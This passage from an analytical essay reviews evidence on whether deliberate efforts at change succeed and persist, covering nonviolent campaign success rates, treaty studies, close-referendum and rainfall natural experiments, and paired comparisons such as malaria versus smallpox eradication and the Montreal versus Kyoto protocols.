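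Two of the researchers explain in allAfrica's *Mass Protests That Led to Regime Change Had Their Heyday* (2026) that a few miscoded cases could not have produced this pattern. The decline would be substantially smaller only if about ten of the failed campaigns after 2010 had succeeded. The timing also doesn't match changes in the size of campaigns, the mix of people in them or the level of repression. The researchers' measures of these factors are crude, and they say they don't know why the good years began or ended.

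Maksimovic and Raqib (2026) argue in *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?* that researchers miss real gains when they measure success by whether one wave of protest removes one leader. This is a fair objection for movements that lose at first and win ten years later. But counting those later wins would also raise the success rate of earlier decades, so the objection can't by itself explain the fall in success rates.

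### The 3.5 percent rule

The best-known finding from these data is that no government had survived once 3.5 percent of its population took part in a campaign's peak event. In a country of 50 million, that is 1.75 million people at a single event, not counting people who took part only on other days. Chenoweth presented the figure in a 2013 talk, and an organiser quoted in Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) calls it "kind of a golden rule" among activists.

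*Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024) describes the rule as a tendency and names Bahrain as an exception. More than 6 percent of Bahrain's population joined the protests that began in 2011, but the monarchy survived. Writers on the rule often add a failed armed revolt in Brunei in 1962. The magazine Convergence also cites the Palestinian uprising of 1990, which failed with an estimated 3.45 percent of the population taking part, about 2,000 people short of the threshold.

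The threshold isn't necessary either, since most successful nonviolent movements never reached it. Very large crowds are partly a sign that a movement already has wide support and good organisation. Nearly all the campaigns in the data took place before the rule was known. Chenoweth warns that it may stop working once organisers aim for the number without doing the groundwork that used to produce it. The data are weak evidence about reform movements, whose aims a government can grant without giving up power.

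### International treaties

The largest study of treaties, published in 2022 by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues, measured average effects rather than counting successes. Hoffman says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that a ten-year search through 24,096 records found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects. Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine, and that the analysis covered 53 treaties. A group of treaties counted as working if its members moved in the intended direction by more than chance would explain.

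Treaties on trade and finance worked, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security did not. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results and was associated with more child labour in the studies. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that little will happen if they break them.

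Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results. The other three design features studied, which were rules on complaints, oversight and transparency, made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated among fewer countries seemed to do better. Effects were larger at signing than after ratification, so the researchers suspected that the negotiations themselves change how governments behave.

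The title "do not work" is stronger than the study can support, because failing to detect an effect does not show that there is none. The 53 treaties are a tiny fraction of the more than 250,000 in existence, and individual treaties, such as the one that protects the ozone layer, can succeed even if the average treaty does not. The researchers also combined studies using Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its margin of uncertainty and so rise with the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. Trade researchers often have records for thousands of pairs of countries, so trade treaties may look more effective partly because there is more data on them.

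Countries also choose which treaties to join. A treaty will look effective without changing anything if countries mostly sign what they already intended to do, and it will look useless or harmful if they sign because a problem is getting worse. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accept that this is a serious difficulty but argue that a treaty can attract willing countries and still hold them to their promises later. The finding on enforcement has the same weakness, since governments accept penalties more readily when they expect to comply. That finding is a good reason to ask for enforcement, but weak evidence that adding penalties would make a failing treaty work.

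### Choosing a class for a new plan

There are several defensible base rates for how often unarmed campaigns against autocrats succeed, and the highest is six times the lowest.

| Reference class | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nonviolent campaigns, 1900–2019 | 51% |
| Nonviolent campaigns in the 1990s | 65% |
| Nonviolent campaigns, 2010–2019 | Under 34% |
| Mass movements demanding democracy since 2010 | About 10% |

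The last figure comes from Chenoweth's own research group in the Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, which says governments have defeated about 90 percent of such movements. A narrower class of cases resembles the new case more closely, but its rate is less reliable because it contains fewer cases. The recent figures are the safer guide for a campaign starting now, because the decline is large and nobody can explain it.

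A new kind of plan has no close reference class. Past dams help predict how the next dam will go because the same things go wrong each time, such as bad rock and overly optimistic bids. Past uprisings resemble one another because every government depends on soldiers and officials who might desert it. A plan to eradicate a disease or keep a new technology out of use depends on other things, so neither base rate helps much in predicting its success. A wider class, such as "ambitious plans", doesn't help, because its success rate would mix projects that went over budget with movements that failed to bring down a dictator.

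Planners tend to exaggerate how new their plans are, and most new plans have some familiar parts. If a plan needs a large laboratory and a treaty, records of past buildings and past treaties can inform the estimate for each part. Combining these estimates takes care, as Flyvbjerg's one-in-a-thousand estimate showed. Two steps that each have a 50 percent chance will both succeed 25 percent of the time if they are unrelated, but up to 50 percent of the time if the same conditions favour both. Some common parts still lack good data on success rates. Effective Thesis' *The impact of social movements*, a guide for students choosing research topics, lists the success rate of political lobbying among the questions still to be investigated.

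## Natural experiments on whether deliberate change lasts

Success rates can't show what campaigns caused, because some of the changes they sought would have happened anyway. Natural experiments come closer by comparing cases separated by little more than luck. They suggest that a narrow win in an American referendum makes a large difference to which laws are in force a century later. Researchers have also measured the effects of protests and of economics courses for judges, but over shorter periods. Whether anyone can shape the very distant future is a separate question, and most of the argument about it concerns technology that doesn't exist yet.

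### What a close vote can show

Suppose two American states vote on the same law. It passes in one with 50.1 percent and fails in the other with 49.9 percent. If a million people vote in each state, the results differ by 2,000 votes, which bad weather or a misleading headline could explain. Public support is practically the same in both states, but only one has the law. If that state still has the law 40 years later and the other still doesn't, the vote itself is a likely reason.

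We can learn little from comparing one pair of states, since they differ in other ways, so researchers collect hundreds of close votes and expect those differences to average out. Few votes fall within 0.1 points of the threshold, so researchers use a wider band, fit a line to the outcomes on each side, and measure the gap between the two lines at the threshold. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The method fails if someone can control which side of the threshold a vote lands on, for example by rigging the count.

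The losing side can also try again. *Dynamic Regression Discontinuity* (2023) explains how this affects studies of school spending. A comparison of districts that narrowly approved or rejected one proposal may also reflect money approved in a later vote. A study of persistence, though, would count the effects of later votes as part of the result, because it aims to find out whether the losers catch up.

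### Laws a century later

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff used this design in a study whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). He tracked more than 800 state policies that had passed or failed in referendums since 1900, all within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. Passing made a policy about 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 and 100 years later. After a century, just under 80 percent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that narrowly failed.

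Out of 100 policies that pass narrowly, about 80 are in force a century later. About 40 of those would be in force even if they had lost, because their supporters would have won later, usually within a few years or decades. The other 40 are in force because they won the original vote. The 100-year figure is the least certain because it can only be based on votes held before the mid-1920s.

Freitas-Groff argues that referendum results last because people stop paying attention. Interest in an issue is unusually high at the time of a referendum and then falls, so opponents of a new law don't try to repeal it and supporters of a defeated one don't try again. He found no sign that voters come to like a policy more after living with it. Persistence was similar across subjects and for policies with large and small effects on the budget, but it was weaker for policies that directly affected many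 people or had been in the news well before the vote. National Prohibition, which few Americans could ignore, lasted less than 14 years.

Close elections can also have long effects. According to LSE (2015), American voters tend to keep re-electing whoever won the first close race, and legislators keep voting as they did at the start of their careers even when their district disagrees. This effect depends on the winner staying in office, while a law stays in force until someone repeals it.

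### What one win is worth

If the gap between winners and losers stays at about 40 percentage points for a century, a narrow win adds roughly 40 years to the time a policy is in force during that century (0.4 × 100). Freitas-Groff thinks the figure is probably at least 100 years, but that includes time beyond the first century, for which he has no data. Charities that evaluate lobbying usually assume an effect far smaller than even the 40-year figure, with a win bringing a policy forward by about five years.

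A campaign's expected contribution depends on how much it raises a proposal's chance of passing. If it raises that chance from 45 to 55 percent, it contributes a tenth of 40 years, or four years. A group that puts a neglected proposal on the ballot may achieve more, because nobody else would have tried. Freitas-Groff estimates that a successful campaign of this kind raises the chance of having the policy later by around 60 percentage points. This estimate assumes that a win has the same effect on the first attempt as on later ones, which he considers a fairly strong assumption.

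Harmful laws persist too, so narrowly defeating a bad proposal can be worth as much as narrowly passing a good one. A law can also be in force without doing much, as Prohibition was in states that barely enforced it. Freitas-Groff measured whether some version of the policy was in force, not whether it still achieved its aim. He also found hints that persistence is weaker where politicians can bargain over the details. In Congress, for instance, bills that failed often passed later in a weaker form.

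Findings from close votes may also not apply to lopsided ones. *Structural Extrapolation in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) reports that school spending raised local house prices where voters narrowly approved it, but that the effect could differ in size or even direction where the result was decisive. In a simulation, Freitas-Groff found that persistence after 100 years was about 25 percent lower for proposals with more than 55 percent support, because popular proposals tend to pass sooner or later anyway.

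### Rain and the Tea Party

Large protests happen where many people already agree with the protesters, so if such a place later votes their way, the protest may have had no effect on the vote. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) got around this problem by comparing places where it rained on the day of the protest with places where it didn't, since rain keeps people at home whatever their politics.

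"Do Political Protests Matter? Evidence from the Tea Party Movement" examines the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and big government, which held more than 500 rallies across the United States on April 15, 2009. At least 0.1 inches of rain fell that day in 588 of the 2,758 counties studied. The paper compares wet and dry counties that usually had about the same chance of rain at that time of year, and adjusts for income, race and earlier election results.

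| Outcome | Average | Difference where it stayed dry |
|---|---|---|
| Share of population at the 2009 rallies | 0.16% | +0.08 points |
| Share of population at the 2010 rallies | 0.07% | +0.07 points |
| Share of people strongly supporting the Tea Party, October 2010 | 12% | +6 points |
| Republican votes for the House in 2010, as a share of population | 15% | +1.0 points |

Rain roughly halved attendance in 2009, and its effects were still visible a year and a half later. House members from districts where it had not rained also voted more conservatively. In 2010, they each cast about one more conservative vote out of the 24 scored by a conservative lobby group.

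To get the effect of each protester, the researchers divided one difference by the other:

extra votes per extra protester = 1.04 ÷ 0.082 ≈ 12.7

The margin of error runs from about 4 to 21 votes per protester. The calculation is valid only if rain affected votes solely through the size of the crowd. Madestam and colleagues acknowledge that rain may also have made the rallies less inspiring for those who came, or reduced press coverage. Newspapers in rainy areas ran about 20 to 25 percent fewer articles on the movement that week. The evidence that successful rallies won votes is therefore stronger than the evidence for any specific number of votes per protester.

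Critics have raised broader doubts about using weather in this way. Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* reviewed 289 studies and found 194 ways weather could affect an outcome without going through the cause under study. According to PoliSciData's summary of the article, the plausible size of these other effects is often large enough to overturn published results. Nearby places also tend to get the same weather, so 2,758 counties provide far fewer than 2,758 independent tests. *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) shows that if political trends also follow geography, standard tests can find a nonexistent effect in up to 99 percent of simulated cases.

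The best defence of the Tea Party result is that Madestam and colleagues repeated the analysis with rain on other days between 1980 and 2008 and found no combined effect as large. If rain changed votes in some way unrelated to the rallies, or if the result came from geography alone, some of those other dates should have produced similar effects. A simpler worry is that rainy places have different politics. A contributor to *When do protests affect policy?* (2017), an online discussion of this method, replied that researchers can adjust for historical rainfall, as Madestam and colleagues did.

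The gap in House members' votes was at least as large in 2010 as in 2009. This suggests that politicians weren't merely using crowd size to judge local opinion, because later information would then have corrected the errors caused by rain and the gap would have shrunk. Madestam and colleagues think the effect lasted because people who met at the rallies went on to organise together. But their data end with the 2010 election, so they can't show how much of the effect survived the decade.

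### Unrest after the death of Martin Luther King

In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) applied the same idea to the 137 violent protests that followed King's assassination on April 4, 1968. Rain made unrest less likely. In counties that were at least 90 percent white, Wasow estimated that being near a violent protest cut the Democratic share of that November's presidential vote by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points. Neither rain before the assassination nor rain later in April, when few protests took place, was significantly related to the vote.

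Wasow's comparisons that didn't use rain showed a drop of only 1.6 to 1.8 points. The rain figures may be larger because they remove a bias that hid part of the effect, because voters reacted more strongly where rain made a difference, or because rain affected the vote in some other way. So the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Even a shift of about 2 points could have decided the election. Wasow used an effect of that size to simulate the election 10,000 times without the unrest, and the Democrat Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon in about 75 percent of the runs. Wasow assumed that every vote Humphrey lost went to Nixon. If some went to the third candidate, George Wallace, the unrest is less likely to have decided the result.

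Wasow also found that counties near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats by 1.6 to 2.5 points. This seems to support Chenoweth's view that nonviolence works better, but the estimate comes from comparing similar counties, not from rainfall, so peaceful protests may have taken place where sympathy was already growing. The political scientist Ryan Enos, quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review, warns against applying the findings directly to the present. The riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent ones, and came when racial tension was close to its peak for the century.

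### Economics courses for judges

*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2022) studies a more deliberate attempt at influence, a two-week economics course that almost half of federal judges attended between 1976 and 1999. It compares each judge's rulings before and after the course with those of judges who had not attended. Courts assign most cases to judges more or less at random, so a change in a judge's rulings is unlikely to come from a change in the cases.

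After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions and ruled against regulatory agencies more often. They also decided economic cases more conservatively and gave criminals longer sentences. Judges chose whether to attend, which makes this design weaker than one based on a close vote. Comparing judges with their own earlier rulings removes any lasting difference between those who went and those who didn't, but it can't rule out that some signed up because their views were already changing.

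Federal judges serve for life and their rulings bind later courts, so a two-week course could affect the law for decades. The estimate covers the rulings of the judges who attended but doesn't measure how much those rulings changed later law.

### Whether effects can last into the far future

All of these studies concern modest changes within institutions that stayed in place, such as state referendums and courts. Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in smaller samples of congressional bills and foreign referendums, but these too were ordinary political decisions. Chance seldom decides whether a country has a revolution, so researchers can't compare hundreds of revolutions that narrowly happened with hundreds that narrowly didn't.

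Some philosophers consider much longer periods, because most people who will ever live may live in the distant future. A common objection is that present actions make little difference in the long run, because later events undo their effects or would have produced the same result anyway. On this view, preventing human extinction is the main exception, because extinction is permanent.

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues against this. It counts an effect as persistent path-dependence if the effect could easily not have happened, is expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes how good the future is likely to be. The close-vote study addresses the first condition, but covers only a small part of the time the second requires. It doesn't address the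 third, since a law can last for a century without anyone knowing whether it still does good.

Forethought accepts that almost everything in history has kept changing, but argues that the causes of that change may disappear. Rulers die, they can't choose their successors' values, and new inventions or rival states upset their plans. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, might remove these limits. For example, a dominant government could give an AGI the goal of enforcing a constitution, keep copies of it in several places, and use the original to check that later versions had not drifted. Leaders might also live indefinitely, or design a population that never wanted to rebel.

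Control might not have to be permanent from the start. Forethought uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a government that is secure for 10 years and uses them to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Suppose such a government has a one-in-ten chance of failing at each stage. Its chance of completing ten stages, which last 10,230 years in total, is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If it instead ran the same risk every ten years, it would have less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 500 years. Even with doubling stages, its chance of surviving approaches zero over time unless the risk at each stage keeps shrinking.

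The dispute is therefore largely about whether the risk of losing control falls over time, and how fast. In Freitas-Groff's data, the effect of a vote fades more slowly after the first few decades. If the effect halved every 50 years, less than a millionth of it would remain after 1,000 years, but nobody can tell from one century of data whether it will keep shrinking or level off.

The laws in those data lasted because people lost interest in them, and persistence was weaker where more people cared. Forethought has a different reason for persistence in mind. Nothing would be more contested than control over a whole civilisation, so a ruler would have to keep it against determined opponents. Forethought's case depends on AI making that possible, and evidence from American referendums can't show whether it would.

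## Similar plans with different outcomes

Researchers often study treaties and worldwide health campaigns by comparing two similar plans and looking for what made one succeed and the other fail, since they can't use the methods they use for close votes. Well-documented pairs include the World Health Organization's campaigns against malaria and smallpox, the treaties on the ozone layer and the climate, and two Japanese computer projects.

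### What a matched pair can show

*Paired comparisons* (2008) describes how the political scientist Sidney Tarrow uses paired comparison. The researcher picks cases that are broadly alike but differ in some important or surprising way, then studies each closely to find out why they differ. Features the cases share can't easily explain the difference, so the researcher can set them aside. *Small n-Methods*, an Oxford University Press study guide, calls this a most similar systems design.

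If the same slow bureaucracy ran both a failed campaign and a successful one, its slowness can't explain the failure by itself. It may still have contributed, because a delay that is harmless in one campaign can ruin another.

Ruling out the features two cases share seldom leaves a single explanation, because two cases always differ in several ways. If they differ in five, any one of those differences or any combination of them could be responsible, which makes 31 possible explanations. Researchers can narrow these down by examining what happened within each case. If a campaign struggled for years and then succeeded after its leaders changed their methods, the things that stayed the same can't explain the improvement.

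The cases in a pair may also have influenced each other. In all three pairs, the people behind the later plan knew about the earlier one and could copy it or avoid its mistakes.

### Malaria and smallpox

In 1955 the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), approved a campaign to eradicate malaria. In 1969 it accepted that some countries could not eradicate malaria any time soon. The Assembly also adopted smallpox eradication as a goal in 1959, but progress was slow until WHO began an intensified campaign in 1967. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the Assembly declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

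| | Malaria, 1955–1969 | Smallpox, 1967–1980 |
|---|---|---|
| How it spreads | Through mosquitoes, often from people who feel well | From person to person, mostly once a rash has appeared |
| Main tool | DDT, which workers had to spray again once or twice a year | A vaccine that protected people for years after one dose |
| Surveillance | An afterthought in many countries | Central to the campaign by the early 1970s |
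| Tactics | One standard plan, which local staff were not supposed to change | Varied between countries and changed as evidence came in |
| Money | The United States gave over 85% of WHO's special malaria fund, then stopped in 1963 | About $100 million through WHO from 1967 to 1979, including donated vaccine |

The malaria plan was to spray DDT, a long-lasting insecticide, on the inside walls of houses, where mosquitoes often rest after biting. A mathematical model from the 1950s showed why this should work so well. Suppose a mosquito has a 90 percent chance of surviving each day and the parasite needs ten days to develop inside it. About 35 percent of infected mosquitoes then live long enough to infect someone (0.9¹⁰). If spraying cuts daily survival to 60 percent, only 0.6 percent live that long. By comparison, halving the number of mosquitoes would only halve infectious bites. After a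 few years without transmission, the parasite would die out in people and spraying could stop.

*Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) describes how the campaign turned this idea into a rigid procedure. Its planners assumed they already knew everything necessary and needed no more research. They dropped older measures such as draining marshes, and preferred to train new staff because experienced malaria scientists kept adapting the plan to local conditions. International money went only to countries that accepted WHO's goal and methods.

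Insects in Greece were already resisting DDT in 1951. Supporters of the campaign to eradicate malaria treated this as a reason to hurry, before the insecticide stopped working. In southern Mexico, mosquitoes avoided sprayed surfaces, but the campaign did not recognise "problem areas" like this until the mid-1960s. Critics had pointed out in 1955 that nobody had a workable plan for tropical Africa.

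The campaign was also bad at noticing when malaria came back. WHO's experts suggested numerical signs that a country might be ready to stop spraying, such as fewer than 0.5 infections a year per 1,000 people. They meant these as guides, but managers treated them as thresholds for moving to the next phase. In Sri Lanka, which had been a model for training malaria scientists, malaria worsened for four years without a proper response, and a serious epidemic followed in 1968 and 1969.

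The smallpox campaign started badly too. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* (Cohen, 2019) reports that when WHO first tested vaccine from different countries, fewer than 10 percent of the samples were good enough. WHO sent consultants to the laboratories and had two reference centres check the results. The share of acceptable batches rose from 31 percent in 1967 to 96 percent in 1976. A new two-pronged needle also made vaccination simpler.

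WHO originally aimed to vaccinate at least 80 percent of every population against smallpox. Simple epidemic theory gives a similar figure. If each case infects R people when nobody is immune, an outbreak shrinks once more than 1 − 1/R of the population is immune. For an R of 5, which is within the usual range of estimates for smallpox, that threshold is 80 percent. But the formula assumes that people mix at random. Unvaccinated people often live near each other, and smallpox kept spreading among them in places with high coverage. WHO then raised the target to 100 percent in response.

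A better method emerged in December 1966, when the American epidemiologist William Foege did not have enough vaccine for everyone during an outbreak in eastern Nigeria. He asked missionaries with two-way radios to find out which villages had cases. His team then vaccinated people in those villages and in the places where family visits and markets were likely to carry the virus next. The outbreak ended although most people in the region were still unvaccinated.

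Epidemiologists now call this ring vaccination. It works well against smallpox because the rash makes cases easy to find and the vaccine still protects people who receive it within a few days of exposure. WHO changed its advice and pressed other countries to adopt the method, although many resisted. India had vaccinated on a huge scale without eliminating smallpox. In 1973 it began large house-to-house searches, and it later offered 100 rupees to anyone who reported an unknown outbreak. Its last locally acquired case was in 1975.

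Parts of the new strategy predated the Nigerian experience. WHO's plan for 1967 combined mass vaccination with surveillance, and in the nineteenth century the English city of Leicester had relied on finding and isolating cases. Foege's team showed how much could be achieved with little vaccine, and WHO was willing to change its plan as a result.

### Why smallpox eradication succeeded

Greater funding and political support don't seem to explain why the smallpox campaign succeeded when the malaria campaign failed. Malaria was the higher priority for UNICEF and several governments. WHO's director-general reportedly wanted an American to lead the smallpox campaign so that the United States would be blamed when the campaign failed. Donald Henderson, who led it, said that affected countries spent little more on eradicating smallpox than they had spent on controlling it. Some new money was still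 essential, because WHO used it from 1967 to persuade reluctant countries to start.

WHO's bureaucracy alone can't explain the difference either, since both campaigns faced it. A Ugandan request for emergency vaccine once took five months to pass through the regional office, but Henderson's staff had already heard about the outbreak informally and dealt with it. They sometimes broke WHO's travel rules to reach other outbreaks.

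The remaining explanations are biology, the quality of the tools and the way the campaigns were run, which are hard to separate. Smallpox was biologically the easier target, but that was not enough, since WHO's first programme against it made slow progress from 1959 to 1966. The malaria campaign had considerable success in 25 countries despite its rigid plan, according to *The Global Health System*. Most of these countries were relatively rich or were islands, and a few were poor but had good health services and seasonal malaria.

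Experts still disagree about how much the rigid plan mattered. *Setting targets for HIV/AIDS* argues that urgency led the malaria campaign to oversimplify and standardise its work. But *Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative* says that eliminating malaria in Africa was impossible with the tools of the time, and Henderson thought that even modern tools could not repeat the smallpox success with malaria. A more flexible campaign would probably have kept more of its gains in places like Sri Lanka, but it very probably would not have eradicated the disease.

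It is also unclear how much of malaria's decline the campaign caused. Nájera and colleagues note that most of it took place where control programmes already worked well, and *A sticky situation* mentions economic development as another possible cause.

Foege described the smallpox campaign as "20 programmes trying different things to more quickly discover truth". Historians such as Sanjoy Bhattacharya also reject the idea that it was a single programme run from Geneva. This approach resembles Hayek's advice to let people nearer the problem choose the method, though WHO still had to test the vaccine and spread what worked. Local freedom also allowed coercion. Cohen quotes an epidemiologist who recalled breaking down locked doors in Bangladesh and chasing people who ran away. Nobody knows how much longer eradication would have taken without such force.

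### The ozone and climate treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gases. Kyoto's negotiators borrowed much of Montreal's structure, including a general convention followed by a protocol with binding national targets, and easier terms for poorer countries. Because both treaties had these features, the features alone can't explain why Montreal worked better.

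Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the Montreal Protocol. The Kyoto Protocol required developed countries to cut emissions to an average of about 5 percent below their 1990 level from 2008 to 2012. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 35 billion in 2012.

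Kyoto did better by its own narrow standard. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) found that all 36 countries that took part throughout the first period complied, nine of them with the help of credits from elsewhere. But Russia and Ukraine had received generous targets after their economies collapsed, which made compliance easy. Maamoun (2019) estimated that countries with targets emitted about 7 percent less than they would have without the treaty, while Almer and Winkler (2017) found very little evidence of any effect.

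In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained the contrast mainly by what each treaty would cost and bring the United States:

| | Benefits to the United States | Costs to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| The same cuts by the United States alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |
| Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion |

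On these figures, the United States would have gained from cutting its use of ozone-depleting chemicals even if no other country had joined. Most of the benefit came from preventing deaths from skin cancer over many decades. The Kyoto estimates came from an early economic model and are less reliable, but even if the true benefits were ten times as large, they would fall well short of the costs. The strongest criticism of the comparison is that it treats Kyoto as a finished treaty, when its supporters wanted a first step. Montreal's first version was also too weak to save the ozone layer.

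Costs could also explain Europe's behaviour. European governments resisted deep cuts to CFCs in 1987, when their chemical companies had large export markets to protect. At Kyoto, they pushed for stricter limits on greenhouse gases than the United States wanted. By then Britain was switching from coal to gas for its own reasons, and much of East Germany's heavy industry had closed after reunification. Both changes made a climate target cheaper for Europe to meet.

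Industry's position also reflected the costs. A small number of companies made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals that Montreal controlled. DuPont, the largest, earned only about 2 percent of its revenue from CFCs and could hope to sell the replacements. In 1988 it promised to stop making them. Oil and coal companies had no comparable product to replace fossil fuels, which supplied more than 80 percent of the world's energy, and many of these companies campaigned against Kyoto.

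The substitutes that Montreal relied on were partly a result of the treaty itself. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) describes how companies cut back their research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when they no longer expected new rules. Once the treaty created a market for alternatives, companies found them much faster than they had predicted. Still, these were easier to find than a replacement for fossil fuels would have been in the 1990s. Even under Montreal, progress was slower where substitutes were worse. For example, American strawberry growers won exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide for years after its official end date of 2005.

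The treaties also gave governments different reasons to join and comply. Montreal banned its members from trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty. A country that stayed out would lose access to the main suppliers and markets, and this threat grew as more countries joined. Kyoto had no such rule. A country that missed its target by 100 million tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 million in the next period, but it could avoid this by refusing a new target. The economist Scott Barrett considers trade restrictions crucial to Montreal's success. Such restrictions would be much harder to use for the climate, because factories use fossil fuels to make almost everything.

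Montreal was easier to tighten as well. Its members can vote to speed up the schedule for a chemical they already control, and the vote binds all of them without another ratification. In 1987 they agreed to halve CFC use by the end of the century. In 1990 they decided to end it in developed countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. They also created a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. In November 2026 they agreed to give the fund $695 million over the next three years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Each new set of Kyoto targets needed a new agreement, and the agreement for 2013 to 2020 didn't take effect until the last day of that period.

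All these differences favoured Montreal, so we can't tell from comparing the two treaties which mattered most. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) offer a better test because they came under both. They replaced many CFCs and do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Kyoto covered them from the start, and their global emissions kept rising. In 2016 the Montreal countries agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs on a fixed schedule. WMO, the UN's weather agency, reports that 164 parties have ratified the agreement and expects it to prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

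The chemicals were the same, so this is some evidence for Montreal's design, including its trade rules and its fund. But by 2016 companies had developed alternatives to HFCs, and many companies supported the change. A treaty with the same rules might have achieved much less in 1997.

### How far the ozone layer has recovered

The ozone layer is recovering, but slowly, because the chemicals that deplete it stay in the air for decades. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if countries keep their current policies, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

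The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring (NOAA, 2026), but unusual winds over Antarctica made it that large. It would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air still contained as much of the harmful chemicals as it did in 2000.

The treaty also has gaps. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and Lickley, 2026) explains that it does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals used as feedstocks, the raw materials for other products. Experts had assumed that 0.5 percent of these feedstocks escaped into the air. The new projection is 3.6 percent through the rest of the century, and the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*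 says this could delay ozone recovery outside the polar regions by 6 to 11 years. In 2025, governments postponed a decision on feedstocks (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

Independent measurements have helped expose cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years even though its production was supposed to have stopped. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government took action. At the 2026 meeting, members discussed a similar gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, but could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations.

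### Two Japanese computer projects

In the 1970s Japanese companies feared that IBM was about to introduce computers they could not match, just as Japan was opening its market to foreign competitors. In 1976 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) brought five of the Japanese companies together to work on very large-scale integration (VLSI), the technology for putting huge numbers of transistors on a chip. Six years later it used a similar consortium, including the same five companies, for a project on "fifth generation" computers. These were supposed to reason from stored knowledge and communicate with people in ordinary language.

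| | VLSI project, 1976–1980 | Fifth Generation project, 1982–1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Make the chips that future computers would need | Build a new kind of intelligent computer |
| Approach | Several ways of drawing finer circuits on silicon | Logic programming on many processors at once |
| Companies | Five | Eight |
| Cost | About ¥70 billion, more than half of it from the companies | About ¥54 billion, nearly all from the government |
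| Cost per year | About ¥17.5 billion | About ¥5 billion |

The VLSI companies did most of the work in their own laboratories, but they also shared one in Kawasaki. Rival teams there tried different machines for drawing circuits, so the project did not depend on a single method. The project also worked with suppliers such as Nikon and Canon, which became leading makers of chip-making equipment. By the mid-1980s Japanese companies made most of the world's memory chips.

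The Fifth Generation project committed early to logic programming, in which a programmer gives the computer facts and rules and it works out what follows. Given the facts that Aiko is Ken's mother and Ken is Yumi's father, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can conclude that Aiko is Yumi's grandmother. The project's leader, Kazuhiro Fuchi, expected that computers with many processors could apply huge numbers of rules at once and that this would be a foundation for artificial intelligence.

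His team built several such computers, the largest with 512 processors, and wrote an operating system for them. But the computers had few customers. Ordinary computers had become fast and cheap enough to run similar programs, partly because of the advances in chip-making that the VLSI project had pursued. In 1992 MITI offered the software free to anyone.

Whether this was a failure depends partly on which version of the plan it is judged against. Early proposals included machine translation with a 100,000-word vocabulary and 90 percent accuracy, but the project later dropped this goal. The project's defenders point to the researchers it trained and its advances in parallel programming. These were real results, but far from what MITI had announced in 1981.

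The comparison rules out some popular explanations. MITI backed both projects, so it can't have been generally good or bad at choosing technologies. The consortium form can't explain the difference either, because both projects used it, and neither can a lack of technical skill among the five companies that took part in both.

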